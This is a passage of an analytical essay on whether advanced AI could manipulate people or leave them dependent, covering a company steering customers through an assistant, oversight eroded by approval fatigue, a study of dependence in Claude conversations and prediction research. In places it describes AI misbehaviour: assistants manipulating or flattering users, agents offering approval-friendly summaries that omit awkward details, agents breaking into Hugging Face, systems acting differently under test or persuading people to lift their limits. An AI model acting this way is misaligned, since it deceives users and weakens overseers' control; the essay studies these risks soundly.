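The company could do better still by varying the tactic. Suppose it has four equally good messages, sends each to a quarter of the customers, and learning about one doesn't protect anyone from the others. Each message then succeeds 70% of the time, so the company keeps 70% of the customers. With forty messages it would keep 88%. Varying the message fails if customers learn that the assistant's advice about leaving favours staying, because that lesson also applies to messages the company hasn't written yet. A superintelligence could presumably invent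 new tactics faster than people could learn about them one at a time, so people's ability to adapt depends heavily on whether they learn to recognise the aim behind the tactics or only particular tactics.

Trivedi and colleagues give three reasons why a system could not simply model people's reactions. A powerful new system creates situations that have never existed, so past data do not cover them. There are too many combinations of people, institutions and other AI systems to work through. People also form their own model of the system, so the system has to model that model, then people's model of its new model, and so on. Wherever it stops, it is treating people as fixed again. Trivedi and colleagues cite financial markets, where decades of better modelling have not produced reliable long-range forecasts, partly because traders act on the forecasts.

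This is a good argument that no system could forecast everything a society will do in response to it. But the company in the example only needs to know how quickly one message loses its effect, and it can measure that on a few thousand customers. A forecaster can sometimes even publish a prediction that stays true after people react to it. Markets are also an unusually favourable case for adaptation, because a trader who spots a pattern can make a lot of money from it, whereas the man would only gain a slightly better subscription. Even in markets, price differences between cryptocurrency exchanges often lasted for days before traders removed them.

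The argument is also weaker for systems that learn from people's reactions, as the man's assistant does. Trivedi and colleagues want developers to test AI systems against people and programs that adapt, so that the systems learn to cooperate. I think they are right that tests against a fixed world miss something important, but a manipulative developer would also learn from these tests which tactics still work after people adapt.

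Their other reply is that even if a system could foresee every reaction, people in open societies expect to be able to challenge important decisions, and they will resist, get round or withdraw from an arrangement they think illegitimate. But people can only object to an arrangement they know about. The paper also notes that using a system can change what people want, and if the man comes to want what the assistant steers him towards, he has no reason to withdraw.

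Adapting may not leave people better off, either. The paper opens with a scenario in which three AI booking systems learn to make phantom restaurant reservations for their users. The restaurants' systems respond by overbooking, and pricing systems respond to the apparent demand. The systems have all adapted to one another, but hundreds of people cannot get dinner even though tables are empty. Once a society settles into such an arrangement, habits and infrastructure may make it hard to leave.

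### Days against months

Trivedi and colleagues concede that institutions change far more slowly than AI systems. They also argue that existing rules are not enough, because a capable system can find gaps in the rules faster than regulators can close them. Both points are reasons not to assume that institutions would adapt.

Suppose the trick keeps working after it is exposed, until a regulator bans it 180 days later. The company that uses it 1,000 times a day gets another 180,000 uses, and the company that uses it 10,000 times a day gets another 1.8 million. Heavier use exposes the trick sooner, but it also does more damage between the exposure and the ban.

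Institutions can avoid part of this race by acting before a product reaches people. Drug regulators require clinical trials before a company may sell a new medicine, because lawsuits did not prevent harms that take years to appear. If assistants needed similar approval, developers would have to wait for the regulator before releasing them. This would help only if the trials could detect the harm, which is harder with a system that behaves differently during tests. Approval would also have to cover later changes, since a developer could otherwise alter the assistant once it was approved.

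Institutions can also use AI to adapt faster. Some online platforms now give a language model their content policy as written instructions, so they can change how they moderate posts by editing the text instead of retraining a classifier. This speed is encouraging, but people who want to evade the policy still change their posts in response, and somebody has to notice when the policy needs changing again.

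Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call institutions an important source of stability but say they need serious reform. They also think society's resilience, its ability to absorb and recover from harm, is the most neglected defence against AI risks. This implies that institutions could adapt if people did a lot of work that they have mostly not done.

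### Human vigilance

People may need less help from institutions if they are already hard to fool, as the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues they are in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020). He thinks people have "epistemic vigilance", a set of mental mechanisms for checking what others tell them. They compare a claim with what they already believe, consider the reasons for it, and judge whether the speaker is competent and has interests that match their own. He argues on evolutionary grounds that if listening had usually harmed the listener, people would have stopped listening, and human communication could not have lasted.

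Mercier also cites the poor record of mass persuasion. Advertising and political campaigns usually have small effects when they push against what people already think. Nazi propaganda worked best in places where antisemitism was already strong. Attempts to "brainwash" American prisoners during the Korean War converted very few. He argues that people who are distracted or under pressure tend to fall back on their existing beliefs, so wearing them down makes them harder to persuade.

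Vigilance protects people best against attempts to change what they believe or do. If Mercier is right, the assistant could not make the man believe something outlandish just because he is tired on a Sunday evening. But its goal is for him to keep the service he already has, and a tired man who falls back on what he already does will keep it.

Mercier's evidence also comes mostly from human persuaders addressing crowds they hardly know. The man's assistant knows what he already believes and can choose a true claim that fits it. It has given him good advice for years, so it passes a reasonable check for competence. It ought to fail a check of its interests, but the company can keep those hidden. Mercier's account is a strong reason to doubt that clever words alone could make people believe anything, but it is less reassuring about a source that has earned their trust.

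### Whether intelligence has a single scale

In a 2017 essay for Backchannel, the writer Kevin Kelly rejects the idea of an intelligence far greater than ours. He argues that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless. Nobody can rank an octopus, a parrot and a gorilla by intelligence, and nobody considers squirrels superior to people for remembering where they put several thousand acorns, though no human can do that.

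This is a fair criticism of charts that put an ant, a human and a superintelligence on one line, but one mind can be superior to another without a single scale. If each mind has a list of scores, one for each ability, then a mind that scores higher on nearly every item is superior in a clear sense. Kelly doubts that such a mind is possible because engineers cannot optimise everything at once. Such trade-offs are real when resources are fixed, but an AI developer can use more resources, just as a lorry is both faster than a handcart and able to carry more.

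A system also does not have to be superior at everything to steer people. Kelly expects AI to exceed people on many dimensions, so his argument leaves open whether persuasion will be one of them.

His objection to "thinkism", his term for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress, is more useful here. He points out that nobody can cure cancer by reading every paper and thinking hard, because the answer depends on experiments, which have to wait for cells to grow. A system trying to control what people believe would also have to experiment. Testing a tactic meant to change someone's politics might take years, while testing a subscription renewal message might take only an evening.

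Kelly thought a superhuman AI was highly unlikely on the evidence available in 2017, but he conceded that he could be wrong and that the chance was above zero.

### Ability and power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put the point about thinkism in terms of power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. They argue that power is what matters for AI's effects. Modern humans have almost the same biology as their distant ancestors but vastly more power, because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor consider AI another tool, so they think the fair comparison is between AI alone and people who use AI. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than those people.

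"AI as Normal Technology" accepts that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, and argues for stopping capability from turning into power. An operator can give a system access only to what its job requires, make its actions reversible, audit it, and install circuit breakers that stop it automatically. The paper opposes having a human approve every action, because the human would either approve actions without scrutiny or lose out to a faster and less safe competitor. A 2025 follow-up in the newsletter of the same name adds that many limits on an AI system lie outside it, so it could not remove them by improving its own design.

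This argument is a serious answer to the claim that superior intelligence always wins, but it depends heavily on how persuasive AI can become. A system could persuade people to lift the limits on it, and persuasion is the most direct way to turn ability into power because it works through people who already have power.

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained humans at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. Much of the error in these tasks comes from chance, which greater intelligence cannot remove, and they think skilled humans are already close to the limit this sets. They also criticise persuasion tests in which participants have little or nothing to lose, such as those that ask whether they believe a claim or will give a £20 bonus to charity.

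The blogger Scott Alexander objected that humans faced no evolutionary pressure to become as good as possible at forecasting. The AI as Normal Technology follow-up answers that this misses the point, because human ability also depends on tools and training, and AI improves the tools. That is a reasonable answer for a team of forecasters who choose their own software. But people with AI can match AI only if the AI they use is working for them, and the man would be using the assistant to judge its own advice.

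By 2026 AI had out-persuaded expert humans in text conversations, which makes it harder to believe that skilled humans are near the limit of persuasion in general. This would refute the narrower prediction about self-interest only if the people persuaded had something substantial to lose. Even if that prediction is true, the man is still exposed, because an AI could steer him a long way through choices that are not clearly against his interests, such as renewing a decent subscription.

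The same authors expect AI's effects to arrive slowly because organisations change slowly. Air traffic control, for instance, still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century. Slow organisational change would delay an AI system that a ministry had to adopt, but a popular assistant already reaches people directly. Their own example of OpenAI's GPT-5 shows how quickly a change to such an assistant can affect what people use. Nearly a year after "thinking" models appeared, hardly anyone was using them. Their use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing automatically when to use them.

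Results in 2026 weakened the view that superhuman ability was remote. In September the computer scientist Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, wrote that nobody knew how to build superintelligent machines and that they were "many, many key technical innovations away". The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came in November. Lin (2026), in *Intelligence as Infrastructure*, judges that machines now do mathematics better than any person ever has. To a mathematician, he writes, superintelligence looks closer than ever, if it has not already arrived, but many experimental scientists feel very differently. This difference is roughly what we would expect from Kelly's argument about thinkism, since mathematicians can make progress by thinking, while biologists have to wait for experiments on cells.

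Narayanan and Kapoor said in advance that a new breakthrough should not make anyone more sceptical of their view, because the view concerns what happens after deployment. There is some risk that no evidence could then count against it, but a discontinuity might. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, says the framework holds "unless and until" one occurs, for example through AI that improves itself. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan now plan regular tests for such a discontinuity. In their first results, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents had produced. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, expects more from continued progress, and argues in *Import AI 458* (2026) that if AI advances as far as he thinks it will, nobody can treat it as a normal technology.

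The Riemann proof does not settle which of them is right about power, because its correctness did not depend on persuading anyone, and a computer could check it line by line. A system that steers people has to get them to act on what it tells them, and they can ignore it, ask someone else or change their minds.

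## The case that people would become dependent without being manipulated

People can ignore an AI system's advice, but they have little reason to if it is usually good. Suppose the man's assistant has no stake in his subscription and gives him the best answer it can. It correctly advises him to switch services. Next he asks about his pension, then about a care home for his mother, then about which candidate for mayor would do more for the buses. Ten years later, although the assistant has never tricked him, he no longer reads his own contracts and could not say why he holds most of his views on local politics.

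On this view, people lose control through a long series of sensible decisions to delegate, without the system having to outwit them. Trivedi and colleagues expect people to push back against a system that exploits them, but people seldom resist one that helps them. Defenders of the view have to show that people lose something important by delegating and that they would find it hard to regain.

### Institutions that need people

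*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of how this could happen to a whole society. The title refers to the slow loss of human influence as institutions come to run without human labour, judgement or consent. Economies, cultures and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think a larger reason is that these institutions cannot run without people. This protection is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

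In the United States, workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. A woman can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want to earn money, and she can pay for it because she earns money too. If AI does most of the work more cheaply, most of that income stops going to workers, and companies have less reason to make what she wants.

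Companies would have strong reasons to let AI make decisions. A firm that lets AI choose its suppliers may outcompete one that waits for a manager to decide. Workers and employers also stop investing in a skill once they expect AI to take it over, so the skill can start to disappear before AI has replaced it. Workers might get no warning from their wages. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise while AI takes over the first tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them.

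Culture depends on people to hold and spread ideas. Harmful ideas have always spread, but an ideology that destroys the communities that hold it eventually runs out of followers. That limit weakens if AI systems write, recommend and discuss much of what people read. Kulveit and colleagues give the small, early example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing Chat in 2023. People posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and models from other companies could then easily adopt the same personality.

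Governments need taxes, officials and soldiers. Rulers who wanted a skilled workforce and a willing army had a reason to pay for schools and extend political rights. "Rentier states", which live mainly on income such as oil revenue, depend less on their citizens and tend to answer to them less. Suppose a government gets £90 of every £100 in tax from wages. A strike that halves wages costs it £45. If AI companies pay £90 and wages bring in only £10, the same strike costs it £5. The government could also use AI to replace soldiers who might refuse to fire on the strikers.

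People might try to use one institution to repair another. For example, if AI takes their jobs, they could vote for a government that shares out the profits. Kulveit and colleagues point out that people would then live on payments from a state that no longer needs their taxes, which would give the state more economic power over them. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable, perhaps richer than ever, but decide less and less. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to get food, land or energy because AI-run activities outbid them.

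The rentier comparison is suggestive, but it does not show that states always neglect people they can do without. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one. Governments also look after pensioners, most of whom do no paid work, partly because pensioners vote. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners vote in a system that still depends on workers, officials and soldiers. Much therefore depends on whether votes would still influence the people in power once they needed voters for nothing else, and no country has yet been in that situation.

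Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios contain only feedback that makes things worse. In his view, they describe a society sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition, which would be very unusual historically. People also react to what they expect. Customers who believe a bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money, and workers who expect AI to replace them may organise long before it does. He thinks these reactions could slow, reverse or redirect the process.

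He is right that the slide into dependence is not inevitable. But his examples of resistance come from societies that needed their people, and that need would no longer hold. Early resistance has a much better chance, because a strike still does damage while the strikers' work is needed. Yet delegation may look harmless, or plainly good, for as long as people have the power to stop it.

### Believing what one cannot check

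Over his ten years with the assistant, the man also becomes epistemically dependent on it, meaning that he holds beliefs on its authority without being able to check the grounds for them. The philosopher John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that such dependence is often rational, and that someone who insists on thinking everything through for himself may end up with worse beliefs. Experts depend on one another too. Hardwig's example was a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done all the work behind it.

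Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, asks how far people should defer to an AI system. The boldest answer is "preemptionism", which the philosopher Linda Zagzebski and others have defended for human authorities. On this view, an expert's verdict should replace a person's own reasons rather than being weighed alongside them. The main argument for this is the expert's track record.

Suppose that the assistant answers 95% of yes-or-no questions correctly, the man answers 70% correctly, and their mistakes are independent. They disagree whenever exactly one of them is right, which happens in

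$$0.95 \times 0.30 + 0.05 \times 0.70 = 0.285 + 0.035 = 0.32$$

of cases. The assistant is right in about 89% of these disagreements. If the man always follows it, he is right 95% of the time. If he tosses a coin whenever they disagree, he is right only 82.5% of the time.

But if he could recognise the assistant's mistakes, and overrule it only then, he would be right 98.5% of the time. Overruling the assistant helps him as long as he is right more than half the times he does it. Following preemptionism means giving up this gain to avoid overruling the assistant wrongly.

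Lange rejects preemptionism for AI, partly because an authority can miss something a layperson knows. The assistant may have read every inspection report on the care home without knowing that the man's mother is terrified of dogs and the home keeps two. A human adviser might say she was unsure, which would prompt him to mention the dogs. Lange worries that people will assume a system with such a good record has already taken everything into account.

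He also worries that people could not tell when their whole source of information had gone wrong. They can catch a human authority in a contradiction or a conflict of interest, but an AI system may also select the news they would use to judge it. And if a doctor replaces her own reasoning with a diagnosis that comes without reasons, she has no reasoning to adapt when the next case is slightly different.

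Lange wants people to treat the AI's verdict as a strong reason to weigh with their other reasons. They would normally defer to it, but would hold back in four situations:

- The question lies outside the area where the system has proved reliable.
- The system has shown bias or repeated errors.
- An equally reliable person or system disagrees.
- They know something that it probably did not consider.

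This is sensible advice, but it gets harder to follow the longer someone has been deferring. The man will still know about the dogs. He is much less likely to notice repeated errors in his pension forecasts if he has not worked one out himself in ten years. He will never find an equally reliable adviser who disagrees if every adviser he can reach consults the same model.

### Doctors, engineers and markets

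People already depend on things they cannot understand or check. Patients take drugs whose chemistry they do not understand, drivers cross bridges they could not have designed, and coffee buyers cannot check the supply chain behind their drink. Most people are better off for it. If depending on experts has not taken away people's independence, perhaps depending on AI would not either.

The usual reply is that those experts are human, divided and replaceable. A doctor can explain her reasoning in terms another doctor can follow, and one day she will be a patient herself. Other doctors can give a second opinion, and some would be happy to prove her wrong. If she is dangerous, a regulator can revoke her licence and the hospital can replace her, because many thousands of people can do her job.

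These are good reasons to trust medicine, but they do not clearly distinguish people from AI. Doctors can all make the same mistake. For decades, most of them blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid, when a bacterium causes many of them. AI is also easier to check in some ways, since an auditor can give a model ten thousand test cases and no doctor would agree to answer that many. Several companies also sell competing models.

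The strength of the reply therefore depends on how people organise medical care. It is strong if most hospitals use one model, or several with the same blind spots, and nobody remembers how to manage without it, but weak if patients can choose between several independent systems and many doctors still practise without them.

### Evidence from conversations with Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of harmful dependence in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Both lead authors worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. One model screened out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, graded the rest.

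It looked for three things. In reality distortion, the user could come away with false beliefs, for example because Claude confirms that the government is persecuting him. In value judgement distortion, the user lets Claude decide what is right or whether someone is a good person. In action distortion, the user hands over personal decisions, such as what to write to an estranged brother. The grades measure the *potential* for harm, since one conversation rarely shows what somebody really values or does next. Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns*, a summary of the research, gives these approximate rates:

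| Type of distortion | Mild potential | Moderate potential | Severe potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

The rates varied widely by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software.

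Sharma and colleagues also found signs that some of the harm had happened. In about 1 conversation in 2,100, the user seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it. In about 1 in 5,600, the user had acted in a way that did not fit their values. Some had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude wrote, then regretted it and said things like "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, because people who regret following advice may never tell the assistant.

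Among conversations that users rated, those with moderate or severe potential received a larger share of thumbs-up than average, for all three types. The share fell below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values or adopted a value judgement that was not their own. It stayed above average when users had adopted false beliefs, presumably because they did not know the beliefs were false.

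These ratings matter because developers often use human approval to train assistants. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, a program that scores answers during training, on 360 prompts that invited Claude to take over the user's judgement, with 32 answers from Claude to each. Picking the answers that the preference model scored highest did not much change how common disempowering replies were. On those prompts, this kind of training would not have fixed the problem or made it much worse.

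Anthropic concludes that the users were not "being passively manipulated". They asked Claude what to do, or whether they were in the wrong, and usually accepted the answer. This fits the view that people give up their judgement voluntarily. But when Claude distorted people's picture of reality, it was mostly by agreeing with them too readily. The study is therefore better evidence about people who rely on a flattering assistant than about people who rely on one that is nearly always right.

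The severe rates are also uncertain. When Sharma and colleagues compared the grader with human raters, over 95% of its grades were within one level of the human grade. A grader could meet that standard and still rate many moderate cases as severe. At a rate of 1 in 1,300, even a few false alarms per 10,000 conversations would change the figure considerably.

A second analysis, of over 500,000 user-rated conversations, found that moderate and severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not establish why. People may have come to trust Claude more, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

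As evidence about gradual disempowerment, the study is limited mainly by what it leaves out. It treats each conversation separately, so a man who asks a hundred reasonable questions in a hundred conversations looks independent. It also doesn't count the loss of a skill as disempowering unless people need the skill to see the world accurately or act on their values. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS. That is fair for one traveller, but Kulveit and colleagues are concerned about work, where much of the delegation is technical and looks harmless in any single conversation.

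### How oversight wears away

Oversight is people's ability to see what an AI system does, judge it, and correct or stop it. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation". The more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when it fails and they must take over. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies this to AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own and ask a person to approve some of them.

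The best-known evidence of fading skill comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), published in The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology, Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to point out possible growths during a colonoscopy. They compared colonoscopies done without the system in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after.

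That is a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), which is worrying for such experienced doctors after so short a time. But the study was observational, so a change in the patients or the workload may explain some of the fall. It also cannot show whether the doctors had lost skill or were just paying less attention on days when the AI was off. It did not test whether their detection rate would recover if they stopped using AI for a while.

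People can also keep checking an agent's work but do it less carefully. An agent may produce plans and actions faster than anyone can read them while repeatedly asking for permission to continue. Mitchell and colleagues describe the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people click yes without really looking. They also report research on the shortcuts people take. Some users treat fluent prose or citations as a sign that an answer is correct. Experienced programmers assume that an agent will do what its plan says, or that code is right because it passes the tests.

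Mitchell and colleagues think training could then make the problem worse. If developers treat each approval as a sign of good work, a tired reviewer rewards whatever is easiest to approve, such as a confident summary that leaves out the awkward details. The next model produces more output like this, and reviewers look even less closely, even if nobody intends this to happen.

The paper argues from other people's findings, and some of its evidence is thin, such as programmers' own accounts of being bored. It considers the objection that people will adapt, as they learned how far to trust search engines. It replies that a search engine gives people something to evaluate, whereas an agent asks them to authorise actions in the middle of a long task. That difference is real, but it shows only that adapting would be harder.

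Mitchell and colleagues also list ways to keep oversight working. Reviewers can write down their own view before they see the AI's, or regularly do the job unaided. Managers can plant known errors in an agent's work. If a reviewer catches only 12 of 20 planted errors, she is probably missing about 40% of similar real ones and may need a break or more training. These methods look practical, but they take time, and early evidence suggests that users dislike systems designed to reduce their reliance on AI. A company under pressure to cut costs would be tempted to drop them, especially after a long run without serious errors.

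### Stopping a system and doing without it

People did stop some AI work in 2026. After OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, the company paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* says it used the time to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. The new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

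Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes a new rule that staff must pause the training run or evaluation if they cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm. This is a good defence against approval fatigue because the work stops if nobody does anything.

OpenAI's pause is evidence that competition does not yet make stopping impossible, since the company gave up time and computing power while its rivals kept working. But the pause lasted only two weeks, and OpenAI decided for itself when to resume. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's view that its own safeguards prevent the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause. Axios noted that both companies were taking measures such as slowing some releases, but "neither is stopping".

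OpenAI also paused work only on models in development, which customers did not yet rely on. A city can halt work on a new bridge much more easily than it can close one that 50,000 people cross every day. The pause shows that a company can stop developing models for a while, but we can learn little from it about whether a hospital, a bank or a government could stop using a system it has relied on for ten years.

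*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* proposes a better test, which is whether people could reverse the delegation in practice. An organisation may keep the legal right and the physical means to switch a system off, yet have no workable way to carry on without it. Suppose that doing without an AI system costs $c$ a day until people or another system can take over, which takes $T$ days. If the organisation cares only about cost, it will switch the system off only if it expects this to prevent harm $H$ greater than the cost of the gap:

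$$H > cT.$$

Suppose a company uses AI to run its payroll, and each day without it costs £10,000. In the first year, the people who used to do the work are still there and can take over in two days, so the company will stop the system to prevent any harm greater than £20,000. Ten years later, those people have left, and hiring and training replacements would take 180 days. The company still has the same right to switch the system off, but it will now tolerate a fault unless it expects the harm to exceed £1.8 million.

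An organisation can measure $T$ with a trial. Hospitals run their backup generators regularly to find faults before a power cut. Once a year, a tax office could process a week's returns without AI and record how long it took and how many errors its staff made. It would pass the test if it could keep essential work going for as long as it would take to replace the AI. Independent backup systems would help if they did not share the fault that made people switch off the original.

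A company that passed such a test might still be unable to return to human staff, because it could go bankrupt if its competitors kept using AI. Going back would then take a law that applied to every firm, and voters, legislators and courts would still have to be capable of getting it passed and enforced. Reversibility therefore matters most in the institutions that people use to change everything else. A country that can no longer draft a law or count votes without AI would need the AI's help to decide to relearn those skills, which isn't true of a lost skill like navigating by the stars.

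## How far people can be watched and predicted

However intelligent a system is, it can predict people only as far as they are predictable. Researchers mostly do badly at forecasting how somebody's life will look in several years. They do better at predicting a person's next answer or choice, especially if they can see what the person is responding to, and the next choice matters most for steering someone's behavior.

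### Forecasting lives

In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds...*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) used a survey that has followed children born in large American cities between 1998 and 2000. They used over 15,000 variables recorded from birth to age nine to try to predict 484 facts about the same families when the child was 15, ranging from school suspensions to household income. They trained up to 15,160 models for each fact.

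They scored the predictions with a measure called $R^2$:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2},$$

where $y_i$ is what happened in family $i$, $\hat{y}_i$ is the prediction, and $\bar{y}$ is the average in the training data. A perfect set of predictions scores 1, and guessing the average for everyone scores 0. The median score was 0.03, which means that the typical error was only about 1.5% smaller than the error from guessing the average. For 31% of the outcomes, the chosen models did no better than that guess.

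The best predictions were of things that change slowly or follow a familiar course, such as whether the child's parents were married to each other (0.63), the child's height (0.62) and the household's income (0.53). Even for these, sophisticated methods often added little. Across all the outcomes, the median gain over a model with a single variable was 0.01. The gain was larger for height, where the best model scored 0.62 and a model using only the child's sex scored 0.33. But the simple model also scored 0.62 when Cantrell and colleagues added how tall the child had been for their age at nine.

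These results come from 2,121 families and a six-year gap with no new information. Cantrell and colleagues used standard methods and accept that newer methods, or much larger government and commercial records, might give better results.

A forecasting contest in the Netherlands used much larger records. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes how 147 researchers competed to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023, using data up to the end of 2020. All of them could use a survey with known outcomes for 1,382 people. A smaller group could also use government registers on about six million people, with details of their income, education, housing and family ties, in many cases going back to the mid-1990s.

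Most people do not have a child in any given three years, so a model that predicted "no child" for everyone would be correct for 85% of the people in the registers without identifying any new parents. The contest therefore used the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of people predicted to have a child who did. Recall is the share of new parents whom the model identified.

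$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The best model using the registers had a precision of 55% and a recall of 64%, which gives an F1 score of 0.59. The best survey model had almost the same recall, 66%, but a precision of 91%, so it scored 0.76.

| Basis of the prediction | Registers | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Basic facts such as age, partner and existing children | 0.19 | 0.25 |
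| Stated intentions alone | not available | 0.64 |
| Best model | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Estimated ceiling set by chance | 0.88–0.96 | 0.86–0.94 |

The stated intentions were people's answers about whether and when they meant to have a child or another child. Only 38% of the survey models beat a simple prediction from those answers. When Sivak and colleagues retrained two of the top models without those answers, the scores dropped substantially, so the rest of the survey data could not fully replace them.

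The comparison with the registers somewhat favors the survey, because a high F1 score is easier to get when the event is more common, and 22% of people in the survey had a child, compared with 15% in the registers. After Sivak and colleagues adjusted for this in two ways, the best survey model scored 0.63 to 0.68, still higher than the registers. They did not adjust the score for intentions alone. A cautious reading is that people's stated plans predicted whether they would have a child at least about as well as decades of records on millions of people.

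The ceiling comes from a simulation in which everyone knew whether they wanted a child and acted on it, but chance still affected how quickly couples conceived, whether pregnancies failed and whether contraception failed. Sivak and colleagues chose cautious assumptions and left out other kinds of luck, such as meeting a partner or losing a job, so the true ceiling may be lower. A superintelligence could probably close some of the gap between 0.76 and the ceiling, but it would need better information as well as better reasoning. Very different methods, including a fine-tuned language model, got similar scores from the registers, and the five best models all missed the same 21% of new parents, which suggests that the records lacked the information needed for better predictions.

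A register may show that a woman has moved to a bigger flat, but not whether she wants the extra room for a baby or a desk. An AI assistant has an advantage over a statistics office because people tell it what they plan to do. The man in the earlier example revealed that he was thinking of leaving when he asked his assistant whether he should switch to a rival, before he had done anything a register could record. How much people confide in a system may therefore matter more than how many records it holds.

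### Predicting the next choice

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) presents Centaur, the most ambitious attempt to predict human choices in general. Centaur is a large open language model (70 billion parameters) that was trained further on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, in which about 60,000 people made over 10 million choices. In one common type of experiment, a person repeatedly picks one of two slot machines and sees what it pays. Given the instructions, the choices so far and their results, Centaur assigns a probability to each possible next choice.

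On people it had not seen in training, Centaur had an average negative log-likelihood of 0.44, against 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for the particular experiments. Lower is better. A score of 0.44 corresponds to giving the choice that the person actually made a probability of

$$e^{-0.44} \approx 64\%,$$

and 0.56 corresponds to about 57%. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments where Binz and colleagues compared them.

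Prediction of this kind takes little computing power. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) trained fourteen smaller models on the same data, each in 3 to 49 hours on a single graphics processor. With the right settings, a model with 0.6 billion parameters matched the paper's reproduction of Centaur at predicting new people in familiar experiments. Larger models did barely better on this test, and all of them seemed to have reached a ceiling. In new kinds of experiments, however, larger models did clearly better, with no sign of a ceiling.

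This suggests that in a familiar situation with plenty of data, a superintelligence might predict people only slightly better than a small program does, because much of the remaining error comes from noise in the way people choose. It would have a larger advantage when people face something new. Oh and Gobet add that the apparent limit on accuracy could come from the training method instead of from human behaviour, in which case a better method might exceed it.

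They also tested which information the models needed. They kept the list of each person's past choices but replaced what the person had seen, and what had happened after each choice, with generic placeholders. This removed about 76% of the models' gains from training and left them performing worse than chance. Past choices are much less useful for prediction without that context.

*Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour without explaining the thinking behind it. This matters a lot to psychologists but very little to a company that wants to know which message will keep a customer. The objection in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) matters more here, because a simple specialised model predicted people better than Centaur did in a card-sorting test outside Centaur's training.

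AI assistants may be worse at predicting people than the raw language models they are built from. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on experiments with 208,021 participants. The training that turns a raw model into a helpful assistant consistently made it worse at predicting people, and the gap grew in newer generations even as the raw models improved. One likely reason is that assistants learn to give correct answers, while people often give wrong ones. This is only modestly reassuring, because a developer who wants a good predictor can train for it. Extra training improved Centaur's predictions even on tasks that were not in its training data.

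### Digital twins

Centaur learns how people in general behave, whereas a "digital twin" is supposed to copy one person. The twin's makers give a language model a lot of information about somebody and ask it to answer new questions as that person would.

*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) built digital twins of 2,058 Americans who had each answered about 500 questions on their personality, finances, reasoning and opinions. When the participants answered some of the questions again a few weeks later, their second answers matched their first with 81.7% accuracy. The twins reached 71.7% and random guessing 59.2%, which puts the twins a little over halfway between guessing and people's own consistency.

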